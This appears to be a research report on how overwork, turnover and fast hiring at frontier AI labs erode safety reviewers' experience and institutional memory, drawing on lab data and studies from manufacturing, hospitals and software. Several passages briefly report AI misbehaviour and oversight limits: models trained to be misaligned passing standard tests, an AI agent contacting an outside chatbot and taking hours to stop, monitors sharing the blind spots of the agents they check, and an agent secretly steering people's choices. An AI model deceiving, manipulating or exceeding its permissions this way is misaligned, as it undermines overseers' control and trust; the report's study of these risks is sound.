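Pay can make it easier or harder to leave a lab. Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large share packages that they can turn into cash quickly, sometimes within months, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to offer shares that might become much more valuable when the companies go public. A tired employee with several such offers can easily change jobs, but the highest offers often come from other labs with similar hours.

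Money is rarely the whole reason researchers change jobs. Axios notes that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. Safety researchers need these to do their job well. Leike, for example, complained about not having enough computing power.

A lab that pays more to make up for long hours may also change whom it attracts. One of Axios' sources said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

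Unvested shares, which employees lose if they leave before a set date, keep tired people in their jobs. Suppose an exhausted reviewer has $400,000 in shares that all vest on one date, and moving to another job would be worth $100,000 a month to them, not counting the shares. The reviewer is better off staying until the shares vest if that date is less than four months away, and leaving immediately if it is further off.

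If $400,000 in shares vests every three months and a reviewer would give up $300,000 to avoid three months of strain, the reviewer stays until the share price falls by more than 25%, and then resigns for what looks like a financial reason. Until then, the lab keeps the reviewer's experience but gets the work of someone who is worn out. High pay can therefore change the effect of overwork from losing staff to tiring those who stay, so a lab with few resignations might still have a serious problem with overwork.

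Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, although he told Axios that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. Giving up those shares makes his stated reason for leaving more credible, since someone who merely disliked the job could have stayed another two months. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he gave up less security than a colleague with no other wealth would have.

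Share sales make it easier for employees to leave. Someone who has already sold $10 million of shares gains relatively little from another million, so long hours become harder to justify. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. Several people who left xAI used money from its merger with SpaceX to start their own businesses. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings, which can free many more employees to leave once they are allowed to sell. A wave of departures at that point would be hard to interpret, because people who were exhausted, were worried or had a business idea would all have been waiting until they could sell.

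### Why stated reasons can mislead

Some people have left under agreements that restricted what they could say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise. Employees who left earlier may have kept quiet about overwork or safety because of the terms. Safety was probably the riskier subject, so the terms are a poor explanation for the lack of complaints about hours.

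Polite farewell statements can leave out any kind of reason for leaving. Ba thanked Musk and said that he would stay close "as a friend of the team", and Mu called it a "great privilege" to have led xAI's safety team. Someone who wants references, future investors or a good price for their remaining shares has little to gain from listing grievances. Admitting to exhaustion is also risky because a future employer may wonder whether the applicant can cope. Pham himself had scoffed at such problems before he experienced them. Health can also be a polite excuse for someone who fell out with a manager, so these statements can overstate its role as well as understate it.

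Many people leave for more than one reason. Pham named only burnout when he left, but two weeks before he announced that he was burnt out, he wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Fear may have contributed to his burnout, or exhaustion may have made the fear harder to bear.

A resignation can depend on two reasons even if the person mentions only one. Suppose that a reviewer's job is worth $150,000 a year more to them than the best alternative, counting pay, mission and hours. Longer hours then reduce its value by $100,000, and a manager who overrules a safety warning reduces it by another $80,000. The reviewer would be better off staying after either change alone, but the two together make leaving better by $30,000. The reviewer's farewell post would probably be about the warning, because it matters to the public, even though they would have stayed if their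 hours had not increased.

Journalists also prefer to cover dramatic exits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Coxon as a low-level employee of four months whose warning drew 142 million views on X. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at the frontier labs since 2023. Nobody keeps a similar count of reviewers who moved to a less demanding company because they were tired.

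Press coverage can greatly overstate how often safety staff leave over disagreements. If 40 safety employees left because of exhaustion and ten because of disagreements, and the press covered 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, readers would learn of two exhausted people and six dissenters. Disagreement would seem three times as common as exhaustion, when exhaustion was four times as common. These numbers are invented, but a large gap in coverage is plausible because people who resign in protest usually want public attention.

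### How far the cases support the overwork explanation

Few of the best-known departures fit the overwork explanation, and none of those that do were from safety teams. The table sorts 18 people, including those who moved to smaller roles, by the main reason they gave publicly. "Safety job" means the person's main work at the time was safety research, safety policy or leading a safety team.

| Main reason given | People | Number in safety jobs |
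|---|---|---|
| Workload or burnout | Pham, Weng | 0 of 2 |
| Illness | Rouch, Simo, Yang | 0 of 3 |
| Disagreement or concern about the company's direction | Campbell, Coxon, Hitzig, Kokotajlo, Leike, Sharma | 4 of 6 |
| Other or more independent work | Brundage, Sutskever | 2 of 2 |
| No clear reason | Ba, Chen, Mu, Stark, Wu | 4 of 5 |

The cases of Pham and Weng support the claim that heavy workloads can drive out experienced people, and Simo's partly supports it. Pham and Weng also had some connection with safety, Pham through his fear of AI and Weng through her earlier career. None of the 18 is known to have left to look after a child or relative, although carers are among the people long hours should affect most. This is only weak evidence that carers are not leaving, because a parent who takes a job with regular hours has no particular reason to announce it.

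Six of the ten people in safety jobs gave a reason for leaving, and none of the six mainly blamed workload. Six people would be too few to rule out a substantial effect even if they were a random sample. If workload were the main reason for 39% of all safety departures, six randomly chosen leavers would all give other reasons about one time in 20. These six are also far from a random sample, because the press found most of them through their disagreements. The cases are therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect of overwork to a large one that outsiders can't see.

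Leike and Kokotajlo left because they thought OpenAI took too little care. Departures for that reason remove cautious people more reliably than overwork would by driving out older people and parents. They are therefore better evidence that labs lose worried people directly, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with evaporating water. If Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly right, about 14 people left a group of 30 within months, although some may have had other reasons.

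Long hours and disagreements over safety may also have a common cause. A lab racing a rival to a launch date asks its staff to work late and gives its reviewers less time, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4o. Labs with the longest hours could then lose the most safety staff even if nobody left because of the hours. If a lab hired enough people to cut the working week to 50 hours but kept its launch dates, tired employees would have less reason to leave, but someone with Coxon's objection would have as much reason as before.

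## How departures and rapid hiring reduce experience

When a reviewer resigns, the lab loses what that person knew, whether they left over exhaustion, a dispute or a better offer. A lab can also become less experienced without losing anyone if it hires so quickly that most of its staff are new. At the fastest-growing labs, rapid hiring seems to have reduced experience more than departures have.

### Turnover at four labs

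The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind's ratio was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But the 2026 figure covers only about half the quarter, because Zeki compiled its data in August, and several prominent researchers left that month.

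Zeki relied on public information and may have missed some people. It also left out managers and executives, so its figures don't measure the loss of safety leaders. A ratio of this kind treats all departures alike. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years with the company, and a ratio that included him would count him the same as an engineer who left after six months.

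In an earlier report, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure retention directly. Among people who had joined a company at least two years earlier, it calculated the share who were still there at the end of their second year. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the group as people hired over the last two years. This report follows SignalFire's own description, because someone who joined six months ago can't have completed a second year.

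| Lab | Hires per departure | Period | Still employed after two years | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 80% | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 78% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 67% | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | 64% | No figure |

The retention figures are older than the others and cover all kinds of staff. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI unit has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire excluded xAI as too new, so there is no comparable figure for that lab, which lost most of its founders.

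The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of how many people leave, because it rises when a lab grows faster. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 people and lose ten. The first grows to 120, so it must hire 30 people, or three for every departure. The second grows to 250, so it must hire 160, or 16 for every departure. By this measure, the second lab looks about five times better at keeping its staff, although both lost the same number.

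Zeki's growth figures make it possible to correct for this:

departures ÷ headcount at the start of the year = growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

If OpenAI hires 5.7 people for every one who leaves, it gains a net 4.7 people per departure. At that ratio, a lab of 100 people that grows by 97 would have had about 21 departures. The same calculation gives about seven departures for Anthropic. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. For DeepMind, the periods differ too much for the result to be meaningful.

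SignalFire's figures are broadly consistent with these estimates. Its two-year retention rates of 67% for OpenAI and 80% for Anthropic suggest that OpenAI loses about 18% of its technical staff each year and Anthropic about 11%, assuming people leave at a steady rate.

### Long hours and high retention at Anthropic

Anthropic has the best retention in both sets of data, although it is also reported to have very long hours, so a demanding schedule doesn't always cause high turnover. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to its researchers' autonomy, clear routes for promotion and flexible working arrangements. Flexibility may matter most to parents, who can then do some work after their children are in bed. Belief in the company's mission and the rising value of its shares probably also helped.

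Nobody knows how many people Anthropic would have kept with shorter hours. It might still have kept 80%, or it might have kept 90%. Comparing Anthropic with other labs can't answer this, because there are no reliable figures on whether its staff work more or less than OpenAI's, and the two companies differ in many other ways.

High overall retention can also hide heavy losses in one group. Suppose a lab has 20 carers and 80 other employees. If 12 carers and 8 others leave within two years, the lab has kept 80% of its staff, the same as Anthropic, but lost 60% of its carers. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire has published retention by age, family situation or type of work, so their figures don't show whether this has happened at Anthropic or any other lab.

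### How growth dilutes experience

Attrition and growth both reduce the share of staff who have been at a lab for at least a year:

experienced share = (1 − attrition) ÷ (1 + growth)

Attrition here means the share of people employed at the start of the year who leave during it, and growth is the increase in headcount over that year. The formula describes staff at the end of the year.

| Attrition over the year | Experienced share if headcount stays the same | Experienced share if headcount doubles |
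|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |

A lab that doubles in size with only 5% attrition ends the year with a smaller share of experienced staff than a lab that stays the same size and replaces 45% of its staff. If the doubling lab cuts attrition from 20% to 5%, its experienced share rises by 7.5 percentage points. If it keeps attrition at 20% but grows by 50% instead of doubling, the share rises by 13.3 points.

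OpenAI's growth of about 97% a year is close to the doubling case. With the 21% departure rate estimated above, about 40% of its research and engineering staff would have at least a year's experience there. Anthropic, with 152% growth and 7% departures, would have about 37%, and only 40% even if nobody had left. DeepMind has the lowest ratio of hires to departures, but with average growth of 27% and SignalFire's implied attrition of 12%, about 70% of its staff would have at least a year's experience there. Anthropic may therefore have the least experienced workforce of the three, measured by time at the lab, even though it is the best at keeping its staff.

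Attrition reduces the share of staff with several years' experience more than the share with at least one year. If a lab doubles in size every year for three years, the share of staff with at least three years' experience falls to 10.7% with 5% annual attrition and to 6.4% with 20%. The share is about two-thirds higher at the lower attrition rate, while the share with at least one year's experience is less than a fifth higher. These figures assume that staff are equally likely to leave regardless of how long they have worked there. If long hours push out senior staff first, the share with at least three years' experience would be lower.

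Attrition removes knowledge from a team, while growth gives the remaining experienced people more newcomers to teach. If a team of 100 experienced reviewers loses 20 in a year, the 80 who remain have the same knowledge whether or not the team grows. If the team replaces only those who left, it has one newcomer for every four experienced reviewers. If it doubles to 200, it has 120 newcomers, or six for every four experienced reviewers. The experienced reviewers then have six times as many people to teach while doing their own reviews. If they already work 70 hours a week, teaching is easy to postpone.

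However, few of the newcomers are beginners. SignalFire found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at large technology companies, and that Anthropic was particularly good at attracting senior researchers and engineers. In Zeki's data, 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the past 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Reviewers who move between labs already know how models tend to fail and may have seen a better way to test them, but they do not know their new employer's own tests, decisions and promises.

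There are no public growth figures for safety teams alone. A safety team that stays the same size while the rest of the lab doubles keeps the same share of experienced people but has more models and experiments to check. Hiring can also relieve overwork. In principle, a team that grew by 40% could cut its workweek from 70 hours to 50 and still work the same total hours. The share of experienced people would drop to about 71% even if nobody left, though it would recover once the hiring stopped.

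### What reviewers need to remember

Institutional memory is what an organisation knows from its own past. Some of it is in records and routines, and some is only in people's heads. Safety review depends on this memory in several ways, beginning with the thresholds that determine how a lab treats a model.

OpenAI defines its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do if it finds them. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anyone who revises a threshold needs to know why it was set at that level, and the number alone doesn't show this. Raising it is dangerous if experts chose the level because attacks become much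 more damaging above it, but may be harmless if two teams picked a round number as a compromise.

Reviewers also need to know which tests have wrongly reassured people before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, or to pursue goals their developers don't want. A reviewer who remembers this will be less reassured by a good score on those tests.

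Experience of past incidents is useful for a similar reason. OpenAI has published an account of an incident in which an AI agent reached a chatbot outside the company. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took two and a half hours. Any reviewer can learn those timings from the account, but someone who was on duty would also know why it took so long, for example whether people couldn't agree that the incident was serious or couldn't find whoever had permission to stop the agent.

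Staff can lose track of a company's safety promises, even though promises are easy to write down. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that information about safety procedures stayed within separate groups. "I could never really tell what we had promised," the employee said, and they also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises or who was working on them. When OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had already left, pointed out publicly that the company had dropped a commitment to test models with extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

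Anyone could have found that change by comparing the two documents. It is harder to find out why OpenAI made the promise and whether the reason still applied. Some knowledge of this kind is missing from the records only because nobody had time to write it down. Overwork probably makes that worse, because people facing a launch deadline put off writing notes for future colleagues.

Other knowledge is tacit: people use it but can't fully put it into words. An experienced reviewer may sense that a model's answers are too smooth, or that a run finished too quickly, before they can say what is wrong. OpenAI's "vibe checks" rely on this kind of judgment. New staff usually learn it by working next to someone who has it, which takes longer than reading a manual and gets harder as the number of newcomers grows.

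David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Earlier that year he had co-written OpenAI's public account of how it monitors its own coding agents. His successors can still read that account, but he is no longer at the company to tell them which methods the team tried and rejected.

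### An invented example of a lost warning

This invented case shows how a departure could change the result of a review without anybody making an obvious mistake. A lab tests whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks. The test has 200 tasks, and the lab's rules require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 25% of them.

An experienced reviewer knows that the test environment sometimes freezes and that the scoring program counts a frozen run as a failure. Before reporting a score, she always looks for frozen runs and repeats them by hand. She once mentioned this in a group chat, but it isn't in the test's instructions. She means to fix the program, which would take two days, but there is always another launch to prepare for, and she leaves for a job with shorter hours before she gets to it.

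Her successor follows the instructions and finds that the next model solved 36 tasks, or 18%. The managers who approve the release see only that figure, which is well below the threshold. But 60 of the 200 runs froze, and the model solved 25.7% of the 140 that finished.

This doesn't prove that the model should have crossed the threshold, because the frozen tasks may have been harder than the rest. The only way to know is to run them again, but nobody now knows that they need to be rerun. If the model solved 14 of the 60, its total would be 50 out of 200, exactly 25%.

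The lab could easily have written down most of the knowledge it lost in this case. One line in the instructions would have been enough, and a scoring program that listed frozen runs separately would have been better. The first reviewer made things worse by routinely fixing the scores herself, which hid the fault from everyone else. A newcomer from another lab might have asked on the first day why a frozen run counted as a failure.

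The first reviewer might also have been suspicious because she remembered that an earlier, weaker model scored 22%, and 18% seemed odd for a model that was better at everything else. This reason is harder to pass on, because a successor with enough records could make the same comparison only if they thought to do so.

### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risk, has changed leaders often. The company's announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named Aleksander Mądry as the team's first leader in October 2023. He still had the job that December, when he gave a written statement to a US Senate forum (Mądry, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

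In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that Mądry was working on a new research project. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team in the meantime, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Weng left the company that November, and Candela gave up the role around the end of March 2025. OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) confirms that he then spent three months as an intern on healthcare uses of AI before becoming head of recruiting.

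OpenAI had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness when it advertised the post in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Altman warned applicants that this would be a "stressful job" and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). In early 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro for the post. He had worked on AI safety at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

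In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

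Mądry therefore led the team for about nine months and Candela for about eight. The post was then vacant for at least nine months, longer than either of them had held it. A new leader who arrives after such a gap can't spend a few weeks working alongside the previous one, which is when people usually pass on what they never wrote down. OpenAI also changed the framework in this period, publishing the second version shortly after Candela stepped down and rewriting it in August 2026, just after the July reorganisation.

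However, much of the knowledge stayed in the company. Mądry and Candela moved to other jobs at OpenAI, so Scandinaro could have asked either of them about an old decision. According to Obsolete, a spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the framework. Less senior staff also provided continuity. Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work after Mądry moved, and by April 2025 Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the Safety Advisory Group. The group's leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives.

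Reassignment can still scatter a team's knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors. Zeki found that 13 have since left, and the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind moved most of the original authors to other projects in a single year. Reassigned researchers can answer questions if colleagues know to ask them, but they no longer see the team's work and so can't notice problems in it.

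New leaders can bring useful knowledge too. Scandinaro had seen how a rival lab handles the same risks. In September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano joined the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety and security. He had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI and then worked on AI standards for the American government. Some departures may also improve a lab. When several senior people left OpenAI in August 2026, including its head of ethics, one source described the exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). That is one anonymous opinion, but losing a leader who was bad at the job doesn't reduce safety capacity.

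One lesson from this period seems to have had little lasting effect. After the rushed tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Mądry moved two months later. By April 2025 the *Financial Times* was reporting that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a description the company called unfair. A lab could repeat a mistake like this because the people who remembered it had moved on, or because a rival was about to launch, even though everybody remembered. The second explanation fits the reports of competition at least as well, and better records would not fix that problem.

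None of these changes is known to have resulted from long hours, but they show how quickly knowledge can disperse at a lab.

### Delegating review to AI systems

AI systems now do so much of the labs' work that the loss of experienced people may matter less than it once did. An AI agent can read every old test log and framework, and it remains available when staff leave for jobs with shorter hours. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests frontier models, describe how far this transfer of work to AI has gone. They call it "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

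Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result.

AI systems also do most of the routine review. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity as possibly harmful, out of perhaps 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged records, or one in 2,000. These figures cover the monitoring of agents on the company's most-used internal platform. They don't measure how much of the safety review before a launch people still do.

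Labs have delegated decisions to AI less than other work. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect labs to start delegating some of these decisions soon, because each human step slows down an otherwise automated process. But a person who formally approves a decision may add little to it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. This result is more worrying if they would rarely have chosen that option otherwise.

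AI systems are well suited to recovering knowledge that was written down. The former employee who couldn't tell what OpenAI had promised could now ask an agent to list every promise and identify who was responsible for each. An agent could have compared the two versions of the framework and found the missing commitment within seconds. In the invented review, it could have read all 200 logs, counted the 60 frozen runs and perhaps found the old message in the group chat. A lab that uses AI this way might remember more after losing a fifth of its staff than it did before they left.

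Unwritten knowledge is harder to replace. An AI agent can't look up why a threshold was chosen if the decision was made in conversation and most of the people involved have left. It may guess a plausible explanation, which could be worse than leaving an obvious gap because the next reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. AI systems may learn to sense when a result looks wrong, as reviewers do, and may already be better than people at spotting some kinds of error. But an AI monitor can miss the same errors as the agents it checks, especially if both come from the same family of models. Catching those errors requires someone who knows how that particular monitor tends to fail.

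Experience in reviewing an AI monitor's warnings is new, and it goes out of date quickly. A reviewer may spend six months learning which warnings to take seriously, and then the lab replaces the monitor with a newer model that makes different mistakes. Long service at the lab might therefore be worth less in this job than it used to be. But each reviewer matters more when there are fewer of them. If one of 50 reviewers misses a problem, a colleague may catch it, but if only five people read everything that reaches a human, losing two of them removes a large part of the lab's independent judgement.

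Researchers have planted faults in agents' work to test whether automated monitors notice them, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. It is therefore unknown whether an experienced reviewer at a lab catches more than a newcomer, or how much more.

Delegating review to an automated monitor could also make experience harder to acquire. Reviewers used to learn what a normal run looks like by reading hundreds of routine ones. If ten people share the 50 records a week that reach humans at Anthropic, each person reads only five, all chosen by the monitor because they looked unusual.

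## What turnover does to errors and safety in other fields

Nobody has measured whether departures from AI labs lead reviewers to miss dangers. Researchers in manufacturing, health care and software have compared staff turnover with later faults or deaths, and their results range from clear harm to a slight benefit. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a factory, where the work is least like safety review.

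### Devices built after payday

*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) tracked nearly 50 million mobile devices from a Chinese factory for at least four years after assembly. The factory paid its workers monthly, and many waited for their pay before quitting. On average, 2.9% of an assembly line's workers left in the week before the payday week, and 9.3% left in the week after it. Devices built just after payday were 10.2% more likely to need repair or replacement than those built just before it.

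Payday helps separate turnover from other causes of faults, because the pay calendar has no obvious connection with component quality. Using only the jump in departures after payday, the researchers estimated that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made failures 0.74–0.79% more common. If 5% of devices normally failed, one extra point would raise that to about 5.04%.

Payday could also affect the workers who stay, for example if they celebrate and come to work tired. But lines with higher turnover also produced more failures in other weeks, by 0.21–0.44% per point of turnover. This suggests that lost experience matters, and that the effect isn't only due to the best workers leaving after payday.

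All of these devices had passed the factory's tests. A slightly misplaced battery can work normally at first and damage the screen months later. Workers tested each device by putting it into a machine that signalled a pass or a fail, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company loses experienced inspectors. The assembly workers are more like the engineers who build a model than like the reviewers who test it.

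The factory also lost people much faster than any AI lab does. On average, 5.1% of its workers quit each week. That rate, sustained for a year, would leave a line with only about 7% of its original staff. OpenAI seems to lose about 0.4% of its technical staff a week.

In the same data, ten more hours of overtime, a proxy for tiredness, went with 1.3–1.6% more failures, roughly as much as two extra percentage points of weekly turnover. The overtime estimate is less reliable, because managers may order overtime in weeks that are already going badly.

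### Nurses, doctors and patient deaths

Hospital nurses are more like reviewers, because much of their job is to notice when something is going wrong. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) covers all 148 general hospital trusts in England from 2010 to 2019. A trust runs one or more public hospitals. The researchers compared the share of nurses and senior doctors who left each trust each month with the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission, adjusted for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses.

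They also compared each trust only with itself in the same year, so a badly run hospital with high turnover and many deaths would not by itself create a link between the two. They controlled for the number of staff, so the results concern the effect of people leaving and not only of having fewer people.

When nurse turnover was one standard deviation higher (about 20 more departures from a trust with 1,700 nurses), the death rate was 0.035 percentage points higher. That is 1.3% above the average rate of 2.69%. When senior doctor turnover was one standard deviation higher (about seven more departures), deaths were 0.5% higher.

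These small increases in total deaths could reflect much larger increases in deaths from mistakes, because many patients who die in hospital would die whatever the staff did. If mistakes caused one death in 20, and all the extra deaths were due to mistakes, a 1.3% rise in total deaths would mean 26% more deaths from mistakes. Similarly, a lab that counted only harmful outcomes could underestimate how much its reviewers' work had worsened.

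The link appeared only for emergency patients. Among planned admissions, turnover had no clear relationship with deaths or emergency readmissions. Moscelli and colleagues suggest this is because emergency patients are more likely to die. Planned work may also be easier to hand over. If so, a resignation might disrupt a lab's routine tests less than its response to a sudden incident.

The study can't establish that departures caused the deaths. A severe flu outbreak could both kill more patients and lead exhausted nurses to resign. The researchers adjusted for the season, but not for an unusually bad month within it.

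One result also went the other way, with fewer patients dying when more senior trainee doctors left. The researchers suggest this is because teaching hospitals have more trainees and better facilities, but the study compared each trust with itself, so differences between hospitals are a weak explanation. Another possible reason is that trainees move between hospitals on a fixed schedule, so colleagues can prepare for their departure.

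*Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes* (2025) examined 20 children's intensive care units in the United States. Complications were least common, at 7.7% of patients, in units where 15.0–17.5% of nurses left in a year, but that comparison didn't account for how ill the patients were. After adjustment, units with nurse turnover 10% above the median had about 10 more complications per 10,000 patient-days in 2022, compared with a baseline of 185. The raw figures suggest that some turnover may be better than very little, but the adjusted ones give more reason to worry about high turnover.

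### Departures from software projects

Software companies have staff, tools and deadlines much like those of AI labs. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, examined 3,404 program files from Microsoft's Windows Vista, totaling more than 50 million lines of code. For each file, they counted the engineers who had edited it and left Microsoft before the release. They combined this count with seven other measures, such as the number of remaining engineers and the number of edits, to predict which files would fail in the first six months of use.

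The eight measures together identified 84% of the failure-prone files, and 86% of the files they flagged were failure-prone. They predicted failure-prone files better than code complexity or bugs found before release did. Including departures improved the prediction, but the paper doesn't report by how much. A file with many former engineers may also have been edited by too many people.

Only 33% of Vista's engineers had contributed code to either of the two previous versions of Windows, although 61% had a manager who had. So a company can build a large product mostly with people who are new to it, and some of the missing experience may have moved into management. *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study on part of a large database product but had to drop the measure of departures because no developer had left.

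Audris Mockus tested departures more directly in 2010, using a large project at Avaya, a maker of telephone systems. Code was more likely to have customer-reported defects if developers had recently left the organisation, but an influx of newcomers made no apparent difference. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, suggests that newcomers may have started with simple tasks. Organisational changes explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults, but the code's technical complexity mattered more.

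Later studies reached different results. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) compared the amount of code written by newcomers and leavers with the number of bug fixes in five open-source projects.

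| Study | Software | When developers left | When developers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus | Avaya telephone switching | More defects | No apparent increase |
| Donadelli and colleagues | Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear link | More bug fixes |

The difference between Avaya and Chrome may come from the circumstances of the departures. Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing fast. A growing team has people to take over a leaver's code, whereas a shrinking one may leave it to someone already too busy. AI labs are more like Chrome's team because they are growing. But these are only two projects, and Donadelli and colleagues' unexpected result is harder to interpret because they adjusted for how many people shared each part of the code.

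The open-source result is weaker than it looks. The link with newcomers was statistically clear in only three of the five projects. In most projects, code written by long-standing developers also had more bug fixes, so people may simply fix more bugs in code that changes a lot. At least 80% of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers, many of them volunteers, so turnover there was very different from turnover at a company.

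Averages can also hide the departures that matter most. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues counted a file as abandoned when at least 90% of the people who had written it were gone. At Avaya, the median loss was 130 files, but the worst 5% of losses were above 642. A lab might lose ten reviewers with little effect, then lose a great deal of knowledge when an eleventh leaves, if nobody else understood a particular set of tests.

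### How organisations forget

Even an organisation that keeps its staff can forget, because people lose skills they don't use and old methods stop fitting new products. Economists call this knowledge depreciation and describe it with a simple formula:

knowledge this month = r × knowledge last month + experience gained this month

Here r is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If r is 0.75, an organisation that stops work for a year keeps 0.75¹², or about 3%, of what it knew. If r is 0.96, it keeps about 61%.

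The lower value is close to an estimate for American shipyards in the Second World War, where *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that knowledge gained from production depreciated rapidly. The higher value is close to the estimate in *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 1999) for Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Benkard also found that some, but not all, experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

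If an organisation gains the same amount of experience every month and keeps a share r of its knowledge from one month to the next, its knowledge eventually settles at the monthly gain divided by 1 − r. That is 4 months' worth of experience when r is 0.75 and 25 months' worth when r is 0.96. With fast forgetting, a yard that had built ships for five years would know little more than a yard that had built them for one year. A reviewer's ten years of experience could then be worth much less than it sounds.

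However, Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records and found much lower rates of forgetting at the yards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war. Argote and colleagues also found no significant evidence that hiring and departures had caused the forgetting, so their study supports the idea that organisations forget, but not that turnover is the main reason.

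The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on strikes at two aircraft factories, one of which built the L-1011. While the regular workers were away, supervisors and managers who knew how to build the planes kept working. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Losing assembly-line workers may therefore do little lasting harm if the people who understand the whole process stay. If so, OpenAI's repeated changes in who leads its preparedness team are more worrying than a similar number of junior departures would be.

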